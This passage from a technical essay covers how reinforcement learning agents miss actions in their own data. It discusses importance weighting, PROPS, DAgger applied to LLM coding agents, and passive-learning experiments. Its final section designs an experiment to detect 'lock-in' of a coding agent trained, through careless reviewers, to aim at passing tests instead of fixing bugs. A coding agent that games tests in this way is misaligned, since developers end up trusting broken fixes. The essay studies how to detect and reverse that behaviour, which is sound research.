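In the second formula, we multiplied and divided by $\mu(a)$, which is impossible if $\mu(a)=0$. Reweighting can't supply records of an action the agent never took. Suppose $\pi$ runs the program half the time and would succeed in 60 per cent of those attempts. If $\mu$ never runs it, the weighted average omits 0.3 of the expected reward, and we can't detect the omission from the log. The worst-case loss described earlier can limit the damage, but it can't supply the missing results.

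Very small probabilities are nearly as bad. If the agent ran the program in one attempt per 1,000, ten records would each have a weight of 1,000, and the standard error would be about 0.15. The problem grows with the number of steps because the weights multiply. Three consecutive actions with a probability of 2 per cent each give a weight of 125,000.

Corbin and colleagues used such weights to correct the hospital's estimates. They trained models for three blood tests on patient records and simulated what would happen if doctors followed all the advice. The results still available came mostly from uncertain cases, so the models' AUROC appeared up to 20 per cent lower than it was. When they withheld advice in 5 per cent of cases and weighted each of those results by 20, the estimates matched the true performance. The estimates became noisier as the share of withheld advice approached zero.

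With a random draw, the hospital sets the probability of seeing a result. Doctors who ignore the advice also produce results, but Corbin and colleagues reject relying on those results because a doctor may ignore the advice for reasons missing from the records, such as how ill the patient looks. The probability of seeing a result would then be unknown, and the weights would be wrong.

The policy gradient averages over the agent's current policy, so a developer who uses importance weighting to estimate it from forced records has to weight those records down. Suppose the agent runs the program in 0.1 per cent of attempts when left alone and in about 2.1 per cent with the floor. The correct weight is then about 0.05, and the 210 records count for only 10. The gradient estimate is much less noisy than it would be without the floor, but the average push toward running the program is just as weak.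 To make the agent adopt a better option quickly, developers have to depart from the plain gradient, for example by training the agent to imitate the forced attempts that succeeded.

### Choosing what the data lack

A floor draws its checks at random, so it can miss some cases by chance. An adaptive method uses the data collected so far to favour whatever is still missing. *On-Policy Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning Without On-Policy Sampling* (Corrado and Hanna, 2026) introduces such a method, called PROPS. If a policy gives two actions equal probability, and one has been taken four times and the other five, the next attempt should use the action taken four times. PROPS approximates this rule with a separate data-gathering policy, which makes actions more likely when they have appeared less often than expected under the current policy.

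Their example of the benefit has two equally likely actions with advantages of 20 and 15. If a batch of ten contains the better action only four times, the estimated gradient favours the worse one, because $0.4\times 20$ is less than $0.6\times 15$. The example overstates the problem for most training, since advantages measured against the average would be +2.5 and −2.5, and the gradient would then favour the better action.

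Corrado and Hanna's experiments are more convincing. In a small grid, an agent started in the centre and could earn a reward of 1 in one corner or 0.5 in the opposite corner. Ordinary sampling led the agent to the better corner in about 77 per cent of 50 runs, and PROPS did in all 50. Across six simulated robot tasks, PROPS needed about 60 per cent of the training budget to match ordinary PPO. They did not test language models.

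PROPS makes an agent less likely to lose a good strategy because a batch happened to contain no example of it, but it does not broaden the policy. If the agent runs the program in 1 per cent of attempts, the target rate in the data is also 1 per cent, and if the agent never runs it, the target is zero. However, Corrado and Hanna note that the same update can steer the data toward any desired policy. Developers could choose one that includes a floor, which would spread the 200 checks evenly over the kinds of task that most need them.

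*Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (Sandhu and Parr, 2026) addresses a related problem. When an agent changes its policy, it reaches situations that were rare in the data behind its estimates. In a simulated building with four rooms, a PPO agent misjudged areas it seldom visited and so acted badly there. Later updates taught it to avoid those areas, so it collected little of the data that would have corrected its estimates. Its performance collapsed after about 80 rounds, and it did not settle on the best route.

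One method separates the policy that gathers data from the policy the agent is evaluating. The data-gathering policy changes every round, while the evaluated policy stays the same until its estimates stop changing. In the four-rooms environment, the evaluated policy first changed after 30 rounds. By then the data covered the area around the goal, and the agent found the best route.

On 16 Atari games, the version that waits for stable estimates scored higher than PPO on 11. Six of these differences were significant at the 10 per cent level, and PPO was not significantly better on any game. With 16 comparisons, one or two would pass that test by chance. On 12 simulated robot tasks, the method scored higher on six, and its median score was almost the same as PPO's. Sandhu and Parr suspect that the importance weights varied too much on these tasks because the policies had become nearly deterministic.

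### Expert labels where the agent goes

In all these methods, the agent's own attempts reveal which action is better. If an expert is available, developers can ask the expert instead. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that it matters which situations they ask about.

Suppose the coding agent learns only from recordings of engineers, and makes a mistake at 1 per cent of steps in the situations those engineers met. A mistake may put it in a situation that no recording covers, and in the worst case it gets every later step wrong. It would then get an average of about 11 steps wrong out of 50, or about 37 out of 100. If it could recover immediately, the averages would be 0.5 and 1. More generally, with an error rate of $\varepsilon$ and $T$ steps, the extra loss from imitating recordings can be as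 high as $T^2\varepsilon$, where the loss at each step is at most 1.

The method that Ross and colleagues propose, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recordings.
2. The learner performs the task itself, and the expert states what it would have done in each situation the learner reached.
3. The developers add these labels to all the earlier ones and retrain the learner on the whole set.
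4. They repeat the last two steps and keep the version that does best on a validation set.

The guarantee is that one of the versions has an extra cost of at most about

$$u\,T\,\varepsilon_N$$

plus a constant. Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest error that any single policy could achieve on the situations from all $N$ rounds. The number $u$ is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

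The cost grows linearly with the length of the task only if $u$ stays small, meaning the expert can repair the learner's mistakes. If the agent deletes the only copy of a file, no engineer can restore it, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and the guarantee is no better than before. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, which deep networks lack, and a learner that can imitate the expert well.

With DAgger, the learner's behaviour still determines which situations enter the data, but the labels come from outside, which is enough to restore a lost action. If the coding agent never runs the program, the engineer will still label its opening situation with that action. After retraining, the agent runs the program and reaches situations with program output, which the engineer can label in the next round. If the engineer also neglects an action, it will stay missing.

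*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method for agents that fix software over many turns. The expert is a larger model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, and the learners are Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. At each turn, a random draw determines whether the expert or the learner acts, and the expert's choice becomes the label either way. The expert acts often at first, because a weak learner would otherwise spend its early attempts in hopeless situations, where the expert's choices would teach it little. The expert then acts less often as training proceeds.

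The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Li and colleagues used 466 of its 500 tasks because the others did not run on their system.

| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| GRPO | 11.6 | 8.2 |
| Imitating the larger model's successful attempts | 22.9 | 23.4 |
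| On-policy distillation (the learner acts alone and the larger model grades each token) | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| The learner starts and the larger model finishes | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| DAgger, with a random draw at each turn | 27.3 | 29.8 |

DAgger is ahead of the best existing method by 3.9 and 3.6 points, or about 18 and 17 tasks. The standard error of each difference is nearly 3 points if we treat the results as independent, so either gap alone could be luck. Luck is less likely given that both gaps favor DAgger. The comparison with GRPO is weak because GRPO used only 293 training tasks, while the other methods drew on more than 2,000.

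Li and colleagues also measured how far the learner's choices differed from the larger model's in situations the learner reached by itself. With plain imitation, this distance fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10. The theory predicts this pattern, and developers could track the same number for any agent that can be compared with an expert.

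The method's main limit is that it needs an expert. A 30-billion-parameter model can easily label every turn of a 4-billion-parameter model. But if the agent is already the strongest available, the expert would have to be a person, who would need to write 50,000 labels for 1,000 attempts of 50 turns each.

### What another agent's data cost

Developers who distrust an agent's own data might replace them with another agent's. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) shows that this can impair learning. In its tandem experiments, pairs of Q-learning agents trained on Atari games. The active agent played and learned in the usual way. The passive agent had the same design and trained on the same data in the same order, but never chose an action during training.

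The passive agents generally did much worse than the active ones, even though the same data had been enough for the active agents to learn from. Halfway through training, the active and passive agents preferred different actions in more than three quarters of situations on average.

In a second version of the experiment, the two networks started out identical. Ostrovski and colleagues trained one agent, copied it and stopped training the original. The original kept playing, and the copy trained on the data from that play. In all but the easiest games, the copy's performance fell quickly, even though it had started as a good player.

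Passive agents probably do worse because they can't correct their mistakes by acting. A network has little data for estimating the value of rare actions, so it may rate some of them too highly. An active agent tries the actions it rates highly and can correct these errors, but a passive agent's errors persist if the other agent never takes those actions. Consistent with this explanation, the passive agents did relatively better when the active agent acted more randomly. Training the passive agent on targets from the active agent's estimates closed only a small part of the gap, so errors in the passive agent's own targets were not the main cause.

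The gap shrank substantially when 10 to 20 per cent of the passive agent's data came from its own play, and it disappeared when half did. A developer can therefore probably dilute an agent's own records with other data rather than remove them entirely.

Gulcehre and colleagues later included the same design in a study of whether poor results from fixed data come from a loss of variety in the network's last hidden layer. They found a link between the two in a narrow range of settings, but it disappeared when they varied the settings more widely.

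It is uncertain how much of the tandem effect carries over to language models, which start with a great deal of knowledge and often train without estimating the value of untried actions. In the study by Li and colleagues, learners more than doubled their scores just by passively imitating another model's attempts, and they improved further when they also trained on situations they had reached themselves.

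### A test for lock-in

To test whether a shifted aim is locked in, developers can train copies of one agent on different data and compare what they pursue.

They first need an agent whose aim has shifted. They could train the coding agent for a while with careless reviewers, until it usually aims to pass the tests and seldom aims to fix the bug. They keep a version from before the shift as its partner. Then they replace the reviewers with careful ones, so that the reward favours fixing the bug, and prepare a pool of bug reports. In 5 per cent of these, a faulty test makes the two aims conflict. The copies of the shifted agent train as follows:

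- **Self-gathered data.** The copy chooses reports from the pool and trains on its own attempts.
- **Exchanged data.** The partner chooses reports from the same pool and works on them, and the copy trains on the partner's attempts.
- **Broad data.** The developers draw reports at random from the pool, and the copy trains on its own attempts at them.

All copies get the same number of attempts, the same amount of text, the same number of updates and the same reviewers. At regular intervals, the developers test them on tasks where the two aims conflict, all drawn from outside the pool. They also test them on ordinary tasks, to detect a loss of skill.

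| Self-gathered | Exchanged | Broad | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays with the tests or moves further toward them | Returns to fixing bugs | Returns to fixing bugs | Lock-in |
| Returns slowly | Returns | Returns | A delay, which counts against lock-in |
| Stays with the tests | Stays with the tests | Returns | Possibly lock-in, but the partner's data may have been too narrow or the copy may have learned poorly from them |
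| Stays with the tests | Stays with the tests | Stays with the tests | A fault in the reward, the reviewers or the training method |
| Gets worse on all tasks | Gets worse on all tasks | Gets worse on all tasks | Ordinary damage from further training |

Two more observations would strengthen a finding of lock-in. Disagreements should make up clearly less than 5 per cent of the self-gathered records, because otherwise the copy had enough evidence to change and something else prevented it. The copy should also recover when the developers switch it to broad data, and if it doesn't, the case doesn't meet the definition of lock-in.

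The tandem experiments suggest that the exchanged copy may do badly on the disagreements because it has lost skill by learning passively. If so, it would also do worse on the ordinary tasks. Adding some of its own attempts would help its skill but make the comparison less clear. A better control is another copy that receives only the reports the partner chose and works on them itself.

The test also has to last long enough. In the simple model from the previous section, an agent that met a tenth as many disagreements still recovered but took ten times as long. Developers should therefore train the self-gathered copy for at least ten times as long as the broad copy needed, and check which way it is moving. They also need several copies of each kind, since training runs differ by chance. With five of each, the chance that every broad copy would outscore every self-gathered copy by luck is 1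 in 252.

If the test did find lock-in, an exploration floor might not be enough to end it. In the same model, suppose the agent aims to fix the bug in 5 per cent of attempts. Its own choices then lead to disagreements in about 0.7 per cent of attempts, but the reward favours fixing bugs overall only once that share reaches about 1 per cent. If developers assign 2 per cent of the agent's reports at random from the pool, the share rises only to about 0.8 per cent, and the agent keeps shifting toward aiming to pass the tests. To reverse that shift, developers would have to assign a little over 6 per cent of its reports at random.

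Giving the assigned reports a weight of 50 would correct the average but leave too little data. Of 10,000 attempts, 200 would be on assigned reports, and about 10 of those would be disagreements. The agent would try to fix the bug in one of these disagreements every two rounds. It would be simpler to assign every report until the agent aims to fix the bug in clearly more than 11 per cent of attempts, the model's threshold for recovering on its own data.
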